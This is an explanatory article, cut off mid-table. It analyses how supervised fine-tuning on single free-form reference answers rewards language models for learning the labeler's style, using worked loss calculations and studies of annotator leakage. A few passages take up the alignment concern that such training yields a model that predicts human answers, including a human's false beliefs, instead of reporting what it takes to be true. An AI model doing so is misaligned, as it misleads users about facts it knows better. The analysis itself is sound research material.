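# How free-form answer targets push models to learn the labeler's style

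## One question, many correct answers, one target

A free-form target is a training answer written as open text rather than chosen from a fixed list such as yes or no. Developers use free-form targets to teach large language models, the systems behind chatbots, how to respond to questions and instructions. Each training example pairs a question with one answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. Most questions have many other equally good answers, but the standard training method gives no credit for them. A model can therefore lower its training error both by improving on the substance and by getting better at guessing how the labeler, the person who wrote the answers, would phrase them. This interests researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, because a model that has learned to predict people might tell users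 what a person would say even when it has better information.

If a pharmacy closes at nine in the evening, someone could answer the question "What time does the pharmacy close?" with "Nine", "At nine", "9 p.m.", "9 pm", "21:00", "Nine tonight", "It closes at nine", "They shut at nine", "It's open until nine", "Closing time is 9 p.m.", "You have until nine o'clock" or "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m." All twelve answers are correct, but the dataset contains only the last one.

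The *labeler* is the person or other model that wrote that answer, and the *reference* is the answer itself. *Content* is what an answer asserts or does. *Form* is everything that can change while the content stays the same, such as wording, order, length, layout and tone. An answer's *content class* is the set of all strings that count as the same answer to a given question. The twelve answers above share a class, but "The pharmacy closes at 8 p.m." falls outside it, even though it differs from the reference by only one character. It is sometimes unclear whether an answer belongs to a class. "Nine, but the prescription counter closes at eight" asserts more than the reference does, and whether it counts as the same answer depends on what the customer came for.

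### How a model learns from one string

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving every candidate a probability. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write text, it picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before.

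The network first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

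Training needs a measure of error, and the standard one is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "all", the error is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8. If it continues with "that", the error is about 2.5. The general formula for cross-entropy does sum over the entire vocabulary, but it multiplies each term by a target value, which is one for the actual next token and zero for all the others. Perhaps "the" would have made a perfectly good sentence. Its term is still zero. For a question *x* and a reference made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the total is

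$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

which equals minus the log of the probability of the reference as a whole.

Developers first apply this loss to enormous amounts of web text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model continues text fluently but often does not do what a user asks. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, addresses this by training the model further on questions and instructions paired with suitable responses. As Jurafsky and Martin note in an earlier draft of the textbook, SFT keeps the next-token prediction objective and the cross-entropy loss. Usually, though, only the response tokens count toward the loss in SFT.

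Most of the word predictions in the pharmacy answer test whether the model can anticipate the phrasing. The model first has to predict the opening word. "It", "At" and "Nine" can all begin correct answers, but only "The" lowers the loss. The training program then supplies "The", whatever the model favored, and the model predicts the next word. Here "pharmacy" competes with "store", and a step later "closes" competes with "shuts". The model doesn't have to predict the hour until the fifth word, and even there "9" competes with "nine". It then has to choose between "p.m." and "pm".

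On a single example, a model that nearly always answers correctly can have a much higher loss than one that is often wrong. Suppose one model puts 99 percent of its probability on correct answers but spreads it over so many wordings that the reference gets only 2 percent. Its loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. A second model puts 50 percent on the reference and 40 percent on "The pharmacy closes at 8 p.m.", which is an hour before the actual closing time. Its loss is about 0.7, even though it would give that wrong time to two customers in five.

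Cross-entropy still penalizes mistakes, because any probability a model assigns to eight o'clock is unavailable for the reference. The loss is the sum of a penalty for being wrong and a penalty for being right in words other than the reference's (a short formula separates the two exactly), and training lowers that sum.

### What the other wordings lose

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the reference gains must come from the other strings. Training uses gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient on each score is the predicted probability minus the target value (Ren and Sutherland, 2024, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*). In the four-word example, with "all" as the target, one full-sized step on the scores raises that of "all" by 0.56 and lowers the other three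 by 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Softmax then gives 0.64 for "all" and about 0.20, 0.11 and 0.06 for the rest, so every alternative has lost probability, and the most plausible one has lost the most.

A real network complicates this because it uses the same parameters to score every string in every context. An update that raises the score of one string also raises the scores of strings the network treats as similar. Training on the reference therefore has two opposing effects on a paraphrase. The paraphrase's similarity to the reference tends to raise its probability, but the probabilities of all strings must sum to one, so raising the reference's probability tends to lower it.

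Ren and Sutherland measured which force is stronger. They fine-tuned small models (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets. Every 25 updates, they checked the probability of various responses to 500 of the training prompts, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the reference. The probability of the reference rose throughout. The probability of the rephrasings rose slightly and then declined, although the model never trained on them and nothing in the data marked them as wrong. Ren and Sutherland attribute the decline to the updates shrinking as the model fits the reference, which weakens the indirect pull until the downward push dominates. Scrambled versions of the reference, with the same words in random order, got almost no pull, and their probability fell from the start.

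Preferred answers to unrelated test questions showed the same rise and fall in probability, and so did random English sentences. Resemblance to ordinary English is therefore enough to explain the pattern, which counts against reading the early rise as a sign that the model was learning the content and raising the probability of any answer that expressed it. A falling probability for one exact rephrasing also does not mean that the model has lost the ability to put things differently, because any particular long string is improbable to begin with and a content class contains a great many of them.

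The same arithmetic causes problems when researchers use probabilities to determine a model's answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) examines multiple-choice tests that count the option the model finds most probable as its answer. In one question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water, the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which expresses the right idea but isn't an option, leaving little for the rarer phrase. In another example, GPT-3 had to choose the most populous nation in North America. It favored "USA" over "Canada", but favored "Canada" when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A."

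Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the probability of each option by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that an option no longer scores lower just for being a rare phrase. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. But on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6 to 53.5 percent. The experiment shows that the probability of one string can be a poor guide to the probability of the idea it expresses, but it involved no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what SFT does to a model.

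A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), makes that idea precise by giving each option a set of synonyms, such as "whirlpool bath", "bath" and "bathtub", which is close to a content class. The paper also shows that competition among wordings cannot change which option wins if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. A multiple-choice test can meet that condition, but SFT with cross-entropy has no such threshold, because any probability on an unlisted paraphrase adds to the loss, even when the correct content clearly has the most probability.

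### Who writes the reference

The model can't know the exact reference string for a new question in advance, so it lowers its loss by learning whatever stays the same from one reference to the next. For example, the labeler may answer in full sentences, repeat the subject of the question and put periods in "p.m." Learning these habits helps a little on nearly every example, while learning when one pharmacy closes helps on only a handful.

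Those habits used to come from people, and some still do. The Aya dataset includes about 204,000 examples that 3,000 volunteers, fluent speakers of 65 languages, wrote by hand. Jurafsky and Martin's earlier draft describes three cheaper methods: putting existing datasets into templates, prompting a model with guidelines once given to human annotators, and having language models help at each stage. The last has become the norm for SFT. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that synthetic answers have "largely won" there because stronger models now write better responses than most people can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

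Current practice supports his claim. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the SFT data for its family of open-source models was generated primarily with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, two models from other laboratories. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that such pipelines consume, kept the prompts of existing datasets, replaced every original answer with the output of a "teacher" model, and trained smaller "student" models on the result with ordinary cross-entropy.

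The single-target problem can persist even when the labeler is a model. A model can in principle assign a probability to every wording of an answer, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Lambert describes how Kim and Rush dealt with this in 2016, when they wanted a student to match a teacher's probabilities over complete sequences. They replaced the whole distribution with one high-probability output and trained the student on that. Some methods do pass on the teacher's full probabilities one token at a time, which spreads the credit over several wordings in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. Plain SFT on a teacher's outputs still provides one string per question and rewards the student for matching another model's habits.

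### The claim from 2021

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published "A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization". The strategy is to train an AI by supervised learning on people's answers to questions they can answer reliably. Christiano asked whether the model would then honestly report what it takes to be true or predict what a human would say. A commenter on the essay pointed out that many strings are correct answers to a question, and the AI "has to pick the one the human would use". In the commenter's opinion, predicting that choice requires "a fairly good understanding of how they think".

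The observation matters because of how the strategy selects its questions. If people answer them reliably, the labeler's beliefs match the truth across the training set, so an honest model and a model that predicts humans give answers with the same content. Wording could still favor the model that predicts the human, but only if three conditions hold, each of which could fail independently.

For a model to learn the labeler's style, the loss has to reward predicting wording. Cross-entropy does so in principle, but the size of the reward depends on how much the wording of a correct answer can vary. It can vary a great deal in a paragraph of advice but hardly at all when the target is "yes" or "no". The share of the loss that comes from wording in longer answers needs to be calculated and measured.

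The loss rewards a model for learning the labeler's style, but this doesn't prove that models learn it. A dataset written by thousands of volunteers may contain no clue to who wrote which answer, and then the best available prediction is a blend of everyone's styles. The labeler's style is easier to learn when one model wrote all the data. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on one kind of response and tracked the others, it treated all ChatGPT-written responses as very similar, however much they differed in meaning. They suspected that a language model has preferred phrases that act as a kind of fingerprint, but left the question for future work.

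Finally, the argument requires that a model learning how the labeler writes also learns to predict what the labeler believes. This is the least certain step, and the commenter hedges it with "I think". Suppose the pharmacy has moved its closing time from 8 to 9 p.m. and the labeler hasn't heard. A model that has learned only the labeler's writing habits can still answer "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m.", using a full sentence and the periods in "p.m." as the labeler would. A model that also predicts the labeler's beliefs will answer "The pharmacy closes at 8 p.m." Both models could have had the same loss on every training question that the labeler got right.

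## How the loss divides between content and wording

The loss on a reference splits exactly into a penalty for content and a penalty for wording, because every answer belongs to a single content class. As before, *x* is the question, *y* is the reference, and *k* is the reference's class. A model's probability for *k* is the sum of its probabilities for all the strings in that class. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to check whether a model's confidence in a meaning matches how often that meaning is correct.

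Since the reference determines its own class, its probability is the probability of the class times the reference's share of the class:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid k, x).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum of a content loss and a wording loss:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(k \mid x) - \log p(y \mid k, x).$$

In the pharmacy example, one model put 99 percent of its probability on correct answers but only 2 percent on the reference. Its content loss is −ln 0.99, or 0.01, and its wording loss is −ln (0.02/0.99), or 3.90. The other model put 50 percent on the reference and 40 percent on the wrong closing time. If the remaining 10 percent went to other correct wordings, its content loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and its wording loss is 0.18. Almost all of the accurate model's loss comes from wording, while nearly three quarters of the inaccurate model's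 loss comes from content.

The split depends on the *equivalence judge*, which is the rule, program or model that decides whether two answers belong to the same class. A strict judge might put "Nine, but the prescription counter closes at eight" in a class of its own, while a lenient one might group it with "Nine". Changing the judge moves loss between content and wording but doesn't change the total. If every string had its own class, all of the loss would count as content.

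A class has too many strings to list, but sampling gives an estimate of the class's probability. Nakkiran and colleagues generate many answers to a question, have a strong language model reduce each one to a short standard form, and count how often each form appears. If seven out of ten sampled answers give nine o'clock, the content loss for that answer is roughly −ln 0.7, or 0.36. Subtracting this from the ordinary cross-entropy of the reference would leave the wording loss.

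### The loss that remains for a perfect model

Even a perfect model can't bring its average loss to zero on new questions if labelers could have answered them in several ways. The lowest loss it can reach is the *entropy* of the answers, which is the average of −log *p* when *p* is the true probability of each answer. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Capital letters stand for quantities that vary from example to example, so *X* is the question, *Y* the answer and *K* its class. Averaging the split above gives

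$$H(Y \mid X) = H(K \mid X) + H(Y \mid K, X).$$

Here *H*(*K* | *X*) is the uncertainty about the content given the question, and *H*(*Y* | *K*, *X*) is the uncertainty about the exact string given both the question and the content.

A real model's average loss is this entropy plus an excess, which measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes the entropy to the many choices open to human writers, and notes that the excess can't be determined from the loss on a single word. The excess also has two parts, one from wrong probabilities for the classes and one from wrong probabilities for the wordings within each class. Training can lower the loss by reducing either part.

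The loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses this standard result to describe the best possible language model. In SFT, the ideal model therefore reproduces how often the labelers use each wording.

Entropy also mixes content with wording when researchers use it to measure how sure a model is of its answer. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) compares a model that names random cities with one that paraphrases "It is Paris". If each chooses evenly among four strings, both have an entropy of two bits, but the first model is uncertain only about content and the second only about wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) makes the same objection to token-level uncertainty. Both papers build on a method that groups sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

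### What it is worth to know the labeler

Some of the uncertainty about wording comes from not knowing who wrote the answer. Let *A* be the labeler. Then

$$H(Y \mid K, X) = H(Y \mid K, X, A) + I(Y; A \mid K, X).$$

The entropy on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the labeler is known, because one person's phrasing still varies. The last term, the *mutual information*, is the average number of bits saved by knowing the labeler. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same algebra to other hidden variables, such as the intended reading of an ambiguous question.

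Suppose the pharmacy closes at nine on 90 percent of days and at eight on the rest. Customers ask when it closes without naming the day. Two labelers, Ana and Ben, each write half of the answers, and both always give the right time for the day. For nine o'clock they choose among "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m.", "They shut at nine", "It closes at nine" and "At nine", with matching phrasings for eight. Ana uses the first phrasing 85 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent. Ben does the same but favors the second phrasing.

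The uncertainty about content is

$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

If the model knows who is writing, the uncertainty about wording is

$$-0.85 \log_2 0.85 - 3 \times 0.05 \log_2 0.05 = 0.848 \text{ bits}.$$

If it doesn't, it can do no better than average their habits. Each favorite then has a probability of (0.85 + 0.05)/2, or 0.45, and the two remaining phrasings have 0.05 each, so the uncertainty about wording is

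$$-2 \times 0.45 \log_2 0.45 - 2 \times 0.05 \log_2 0.05 = 1.469 \text{ bits}.$$

| Lowest average loss, in bits per answer | Labeler unknown | Labeler known |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Wording | 1.469 | 0.848 |
| Total | 1.938 | 1.317 |

Knowing whether Ana or Ben wrote the answer lowers the loss by 0.621 bits, while knowing the day, and therefore the correct closing time, would lower it by only 0.469 bits. In this example, a model reduces its cross-entropy more by telling the labelers apart than by getting every closing time right.

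If Ana and Ben had the same favorite wording, the wording would add 0.848 bits to the loss whether or not the model knew who wrote the answer. If each of them always used a different favorite, knowing the labeler would reduce the loss by one bit, the maximum for two equally prolific labelers. With *N* equally prolific labelers, the maximum is log₂ *N* bits per answer, however long the answer is. For the 3,000 volunteers behind the Aya dataset, that would be about 11.6 bits if they had all written equally often, though the language of the question would already rule out most of them.

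The saving disappears when the target is "yes" or "no" and the labelers agree on content. Each class then contains one string, so the content determines the wording. If the labelers disagree, a fixed list of answers still rewards the model for predicting their opinions, though not their phrasing. For example, if Ana says "yes" to doubtful questions more often than Ben, knowing who answered helps to predict even a one-word answer.

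The mutual information is also zero when a single labeler wrote the whole dataset, because there is nobody to tell apart, but the loss still rewards learning that labeler's style. Suppose Ana wrote every answer and the model started out giving the four phrasings 25 percent each. Wording would add two bits per answer to the loss at first and 0.848 bits once the model had learned her habits, a reduction of 1.152 bits. With both labelers in the dataset, learning their average habits reduces the loss by 0.531 bits, and the other 0.621 bits depend on working out who is writing. SFT data generated by one teacher model resembles the case where Ana works alone.

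### Working out who is writing

Even without a name, a model can sometimes infer the labeler from the question, for instance if Ana handles most of the questions about pharmacies and Ben most of those about restaurants. Suppose something in the question makes Ana 90 percent likely to be the writer. The average loss on the wording is then 1.105 bits with only that clue, compared with 0.848 when the model knows the labeler for certain. Adding the name would reduce the loss by only 0.258 bits instead of 0.621, because the question already provides most of the same information.

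In training, the model predicts each token of the reference answer from the tokens before it, and those tokens can give more evidence of who wrote the answer. Each of the four phrasings begins with a different word. If the first word is "The", the probability that Ana wrote the answer rises from 50 percent to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.05), or 94 percent. If it is "It" or "At", which both labelers use equally often, the probability stays at 50 percent.

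Suppose the answer has a second sentence, about parking, that also has four possible phrasings, and each labeler again uses a different favorite 85 percent of the time. The average wording loss on this sentence would be 1.469 bits for a model that ignored the opening, 1.051 bits for one that used the opening to infer the labeler, and 0.848 bits for one that was given the labeler's name. Inferring the labeler therefore reduces the loss by 0.418 bits, and the name would reduce it by only another 0.204. The name helps less as the model is given more of the preceding text. When the finished model answers a customer, that preceding text is what the model itself has generated, so an opening typical of Ana makes her other habits more likely in the rest of the answer.

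Opening words are well suited to this because they can vary without changing the answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), a study of the reasoning that models write before answering, found that "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" were among the most frequent low-probability tokens. It treats them as interchangeable words at points where several continuations are equally valid, but doesn't test whether they identify a writer.

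Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested how well models infer a hidden source under controlled conditions in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated strings from artificial grammars whose rules depended on five two-way choices, giving 32 possible sources. Some models saw labels for these choices during part of training, while others saw only the strings. The models trained with labels had a much lower loss than the others when the test strings also came with labels, but they did no better without labels at test time.

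The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the hidden choices from the networks' internal activations. The classifiers generally became more accurate as the network saw more of the string, even for models trained without labels. Those models could also identify the source from shorter prompts. After about five tokens, the classifiers were near chance on models trained with labels for three or all five choices, but most of the gap between the two groups had closed after 50 to 100 tokens. Training without labels seems to have forced the models to use the early tokens better. However, the grammars don't separate content from wording, so the experiment shows only that next-token training can teach a model to infer an unnamed source.

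In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on real web pages. They put each page's website address before its text for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest. When tested without addresses, the model had a perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) of 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training. After tests with scrambled addresses, they concluded that the addresses mainly served to group pages by source.

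A source label can affect content as well as style. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site in front of commonsense questions, their model answered 60.9 percent correctly, compared with 53.6 percent when they used the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The result shows that a model can associate both accuracy and style with the same source. But websites differ from labelers in subjects, reliability and other ways, so the result doesn't show that a model that learns an annotator's phrasing also learns the annotator's beliefs.

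### One program in two wordings

Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, give a real example of how much wording can cost. The task was to write a Python function that adds two lists using `map` and a lambda function. The reference names its inputs `nums1` and `nums2`, stores the result in a variable and then returns it as a list. The model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 wrote a program that names the inputs `list1` and `list2` and returns the list directly. Both programs add the lists correctly. The model gave its own version a log probability of −36.64 and the reference −84.32. (The example motivates S3FT, a method that trains a model on its own correct answers where it has them.)

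The two programs belong to the same content class, so they have the same content loss, and the whole difference of 47.68 comes from wording. That is about 69 bits if the logarithms are natural, as is usual. The class is at least as probable as the model's own program, so the content loss can't exceed 36.64. Wording therefore accounts for at least 47.68 of the reference's total loss of 84.32, or 57 percent, whatever the base of the logarithms. The true share is probably higher, since the model could have written the function correctly in many other ways.

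The gap measures how far the reference is from the model's own way of writing. The comparison favors the model's program because it is shorter and the model chose to write it. The model would probably have assigned a lower probability to a randomly chosen correct program. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of gap across 84 problems from the dataset, but they selected problems where the model's own answer was acceptable.

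The 69-bit gap doesn't measure how much the labeler's identity helps predict an answer, which would require comparing a model's predictions with and without the labeler's name. Even with 3,000 equally prolific labelers, the name could reduce an ideally trained model's loss on an answer by at most 11.6 bits. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as differences between the model's coding habits and those common in the dataset, or choices that even the labeler might have made differently on another day. SFT can teach the model the shared habits without the model learning to tell labelers apart.

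### Which tokens drive the training

Researchers usually measure the training signal by sorting tokens into types. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the loss as a sum over "capability" tokens, such as code and numbers, plus a sum over "style" tokens, such as "wait" and "but". This split is easier to compute than the split by content class, but less exact. In the pharmacy answer, the token "9" conveys the hour and also reflects the choice of a numeral over the word "nine", so its loss belongs partly to content and partly to wording.

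Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, come closest to measuring how the loss divides between content and wording. They used one language model as both teacher and student. The student saw a math problem and wrote a solution, while the teacher also saw a reference solution. Training moved the student's probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. On ten problems, the average gap between their probabilities, measured as KL divergence, was 0.33 to 0.92 per token for style words and 0.04 to 0.14 for mathematical ones. For each combination of model size and prompt format, the gap was roughly 5 to 13 times as large for style words. Limiting how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute to the loss kept a 1.7-billion-parameter model's performance from collapsing.

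These are averages per token, so they don't give the share of the total loss that comes from style. The list of style words also includes "because", "therefore" and "approach", which can affect an argument. The student learned from its own solutions and the teacher's full probabilities instead of a single reference, so the loss differs from the SFT loss. Still, the result shows that a model can get a stronger training signal from style words than from mathematical ones, even when the teacher is a copy of itself.

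SFT could produce a similar imbalance because improbable tokens cause larger updates. The gradient on the reference token's score has a magnitude of 0.9 if the model assigned the token a probability of 10 percent, but only 0.05 if it assigned 95 percent. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to divide the tokens of reference answers into "core" tokens, which carry the essential reasoning, and "trivial" ones, which could be replaced without loss. When they computed each token's probability under a 4-billion-parameter model, core tokens were mostly very probable, and most of the improbable tokens were trivial.

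Other papers report similar results. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found that SFT mainly raised the probabilities of the least likely tokens, and that the very least likely were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that phrases in which a model talks to itself while reasoning had persistently low probabilities, and concluded that they influence training disproportionately. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), the words whose predictions SFT changed most were largely from the language of task descriptions, such as "requested" and "allowed". Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, changed the predictions of far fewer words, and these were mostly about calculation and reasoning.

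Improbable tokens can carry content as well as style. If the model has never learned when the pharmacy closes, "9" may be the least likely token in the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that rare names and terms explain why ignoring more of the improbable tokens slightly reduced accuracy on a difficult science test. They expect the pattern they found to hold mainly for tasks that depend on logic. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) also found that a minority of high-loss tokens provides the main training signal, but some of these tokens mark transitions in the reasoning. "Alternatively", for example, may be a verbal habit or the point where the model abandons a failing approach.

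Only one of these studies directly compares gradients from different parts of a response. *Muted Distillation* (2026) compared the free-form thought with the tail of the response that follows it, again while a student model was learning from a teacher. The gradient from the thought was larger in 93 percent of cases, with a median ratio of 5.5. Length may explain much of this difference, since the thoughts contained nearly four times as many tokens as the tails. The thoughts also included the reasoning that led to the final output.

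The number of tokens matters because standard SFT gives each token the same weight. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, calculated that in a dataset of questions about housing law, legal citations received 81 percent of the weight and the yes-or-no answers only 5 percent. These figures don't show how much loss each part produced, since a predictable citation may add very little. Citations are also partly content, because citing the wrong statute is a mistake.

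Heimann and Jacob then gave answers, citations and the surrounding prose equal total weight in the loss. This made one 9-billion-parameter model better at distinguishing "yes" from "no" cases. Its score rose from 0.652 to 0.760, where guessing would earn 0.5. Recall of the citations hardly changed. At least in this dataset, the share of tokens devoted to the answer had therefore limited how well the model learned it. In a general instruction dataset such as Alpaca, the substance makes up most of the response, so equal weighting would give the boilerplate more influence.

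## Evidence that answers and models carry the labeler's identity

*Labeler-identity leakage* is information in an answer, or in a trained model, that reveals which labeler produced the data. Four separate findings would count as leakage. A classifier may be able to tell Ana's answers from Ben's. A model may predict answers better when it is given the labeler's name. A model may learn to tell labelers apart without being given their names or asked to do so. A model may also write as Ana would when answering a question she never saw.

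None of these guarantees the others. If Ana opened every answer with "Sure", a classifier could identify her perfectly, but her name would help a model predict only that one word. A model trained on both labelers could recognize Ana by her "Sure" and still answer new customers in a blend of the two styles.

### Annotators who wrote the questions

The first systematic tests concerned people who wrote questions. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets built by paid annotators. For OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote about 5,500 multiple-choice questions, including the wrong options. For CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote about 11,000 questions. For MNLI, 380 people wrote about 400,000 hypotheses, each of which followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. The task for the language model BERT was to pick the right option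 or relation. The training targets were not free-form answers, so the study is about the identity of whoever wrote the input.

When Geva and colleagues added the annotator's ID to each example, accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6 to 55.3 percent on CommonsenseQA, but that gain was not statistically significant. An ID can help only if an annotator's habits correlate with the correct answers, for instance if one person tends to make the right option longer than the wrong ones.

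BERT could also recognize the most productive annotators from their text alone. The researchers trained it to name one of the top five in each dataset or answer "other". They scored it with F1, which penalizes both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA. They were below 0.5 for MNLI, where even the most productive annotator wrote less than a tenth of the examples.

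A model that relies on annotators' habits should do worse on examples from annotators it wasn't trained on. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on five groups of unseen annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, with drops of up to about 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the unseen annotators had simply written harder questions. For each top annotator in turn, they moved 10 to 30 percent of that annotator's examples from the test set to the training set, which they kept at the same size. This should barely have helped if the questions were inherently hard. But accuracy rose rapidly by 10 to 20 points for all of the top annotators in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had mainly lacked exposure to them. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, where difficulty seems the better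 explanation. The test doesn't separate the effect of an annotator's phrasing from that of their favorite subjects, because the moved examples contain both.

### Four people explaining the same items

Subject matter is easier to rule out when several people respond to the same items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used two such datasets, each with four annotators. In VariErr, the annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or was neutral, and explained why. In R2, they rated how closely two questions paraphrased each other on a scale from −5 to 5, and again explained why. The researchers later used these free-form explanations as training targets.

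A classifier used 20 simple features of each VariErr explanation, such as its length, its share of words like "might" and "should", and whether it contained a negation. Trained on 250 items and tested on 250 others, it identified the right annotator for 50.2 percent of explanations, compared with 25 percent by chance. On R2 the figure was 76.7 percent.

Chen and colleagues then tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. An embedding of the item, the decision and the explanation together identified only 41.9 percent of the VariErr annotators, because it mostly reflected what the item was about. So the researchers subtracted the item. If *e*₀ is the embedding of the item and *e*₂ is the embedding of the annotator's decision and explanation, both scaled to length one, they computed

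$$e_4 = e_2 - (e_2 \cdot e_0)\, e_0$$

and rescaled the result to length one. This removes the part of the response that points in the same direction as the item. Accuracy rose to 56.5 percent.

Averaging over many responses helped far more, because topics differ from item to item and partly cancel out, while a person's habits remain. In a test with randomly drawn groups, accuracy on VariErr rose from 57.3 percent for a single response to 85.3 percent for averages of 10 and 96.4 percent for averages of 50. On R2, it reached 100 percent for averages of 10. Fine-tuning also accumulates small effects from many answers, so a habit that is barely noticeable in any one answer could still influence the model.

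With only four annotators, some differences between them would appear by chance. Chen and colleagues estimated how large these would be by randomly shuffling the annotators' names among the explanations of each item, 5,000 times. In VariErr, the annotator accounted for an average of 3.9 percent of the variation in a feature with the real names and 0.6 percent with shuffled names. In R2, the figures were 12.9 percent and 0.7 percent. Annotators in both datasets therefore have persistent personal habits, although most of the variation in any one feature comes from other sources.

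The embeddings include the annotator's decision as well as the wording, so a classifier can identify people partly by their opinions. In R2, for example, one annotator gave low scores to 59.2 percent of the pairs while another gave high scores to 79.2 percent. The 50.2 percent result is better evidence about form, since it comes only from features of the explanation, but even there a word like "not" may reflect the decision. When the researchers removed everything in the embeddings that the 20 features could linearly predict, accuracy on averages of 20 VariErr responses remained at 98 percent. So something besides length, punctuation and hedging distinguishes these annotators, probably what they notice in an item and how they judge it.

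### Writing as one annotator would

Chen and colleagues also tested whether two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, could respond to new items as a particular annotator would. The best prompting method gave the model 50 of the annotator's past responses and a written profile of the annotator's habits. For SFT, the researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter on each annotator's 250 to 300 responses. LoRA leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, the adapter.

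Their own method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), continues from the SFT adapter and trains it on pairs of responses to the same item. One response, *z*⁺, comes from the target annotator, and the other, *z*⁻, comes from a colleague. In VariErr, both had to have chosen the same label, so the pairs differed mainly in their explanations. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(z^+) - r(z^-)]\big),$$

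where *r*(*z*) is the log probability of *z* under the model being trained minus its log probability under the SFT adapter, *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the target's response gains probability relative to the colleague's. Cross-entropy rewards a labeler's manner only as part of predicting the whole string, whereas CAPO directly rewards whatever distinguishes one valid response from another.

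The table shows two measures of success for Qwen3-4B. The first is the average probability that a classifier trained on human responses assigned to the intended annotator when given averages of 20 generated responses. The second is how often the model DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the intended annotator's response when asked which of the four human responses to an item was most similar to a single generated response. Chance is about 25 percent for both.

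| Results of Chen and colleagues, in percent | VariErr, classifier | VariErr, judge | R2, classifier | R2, judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotator number only, no training | 23.9 | 23.7 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
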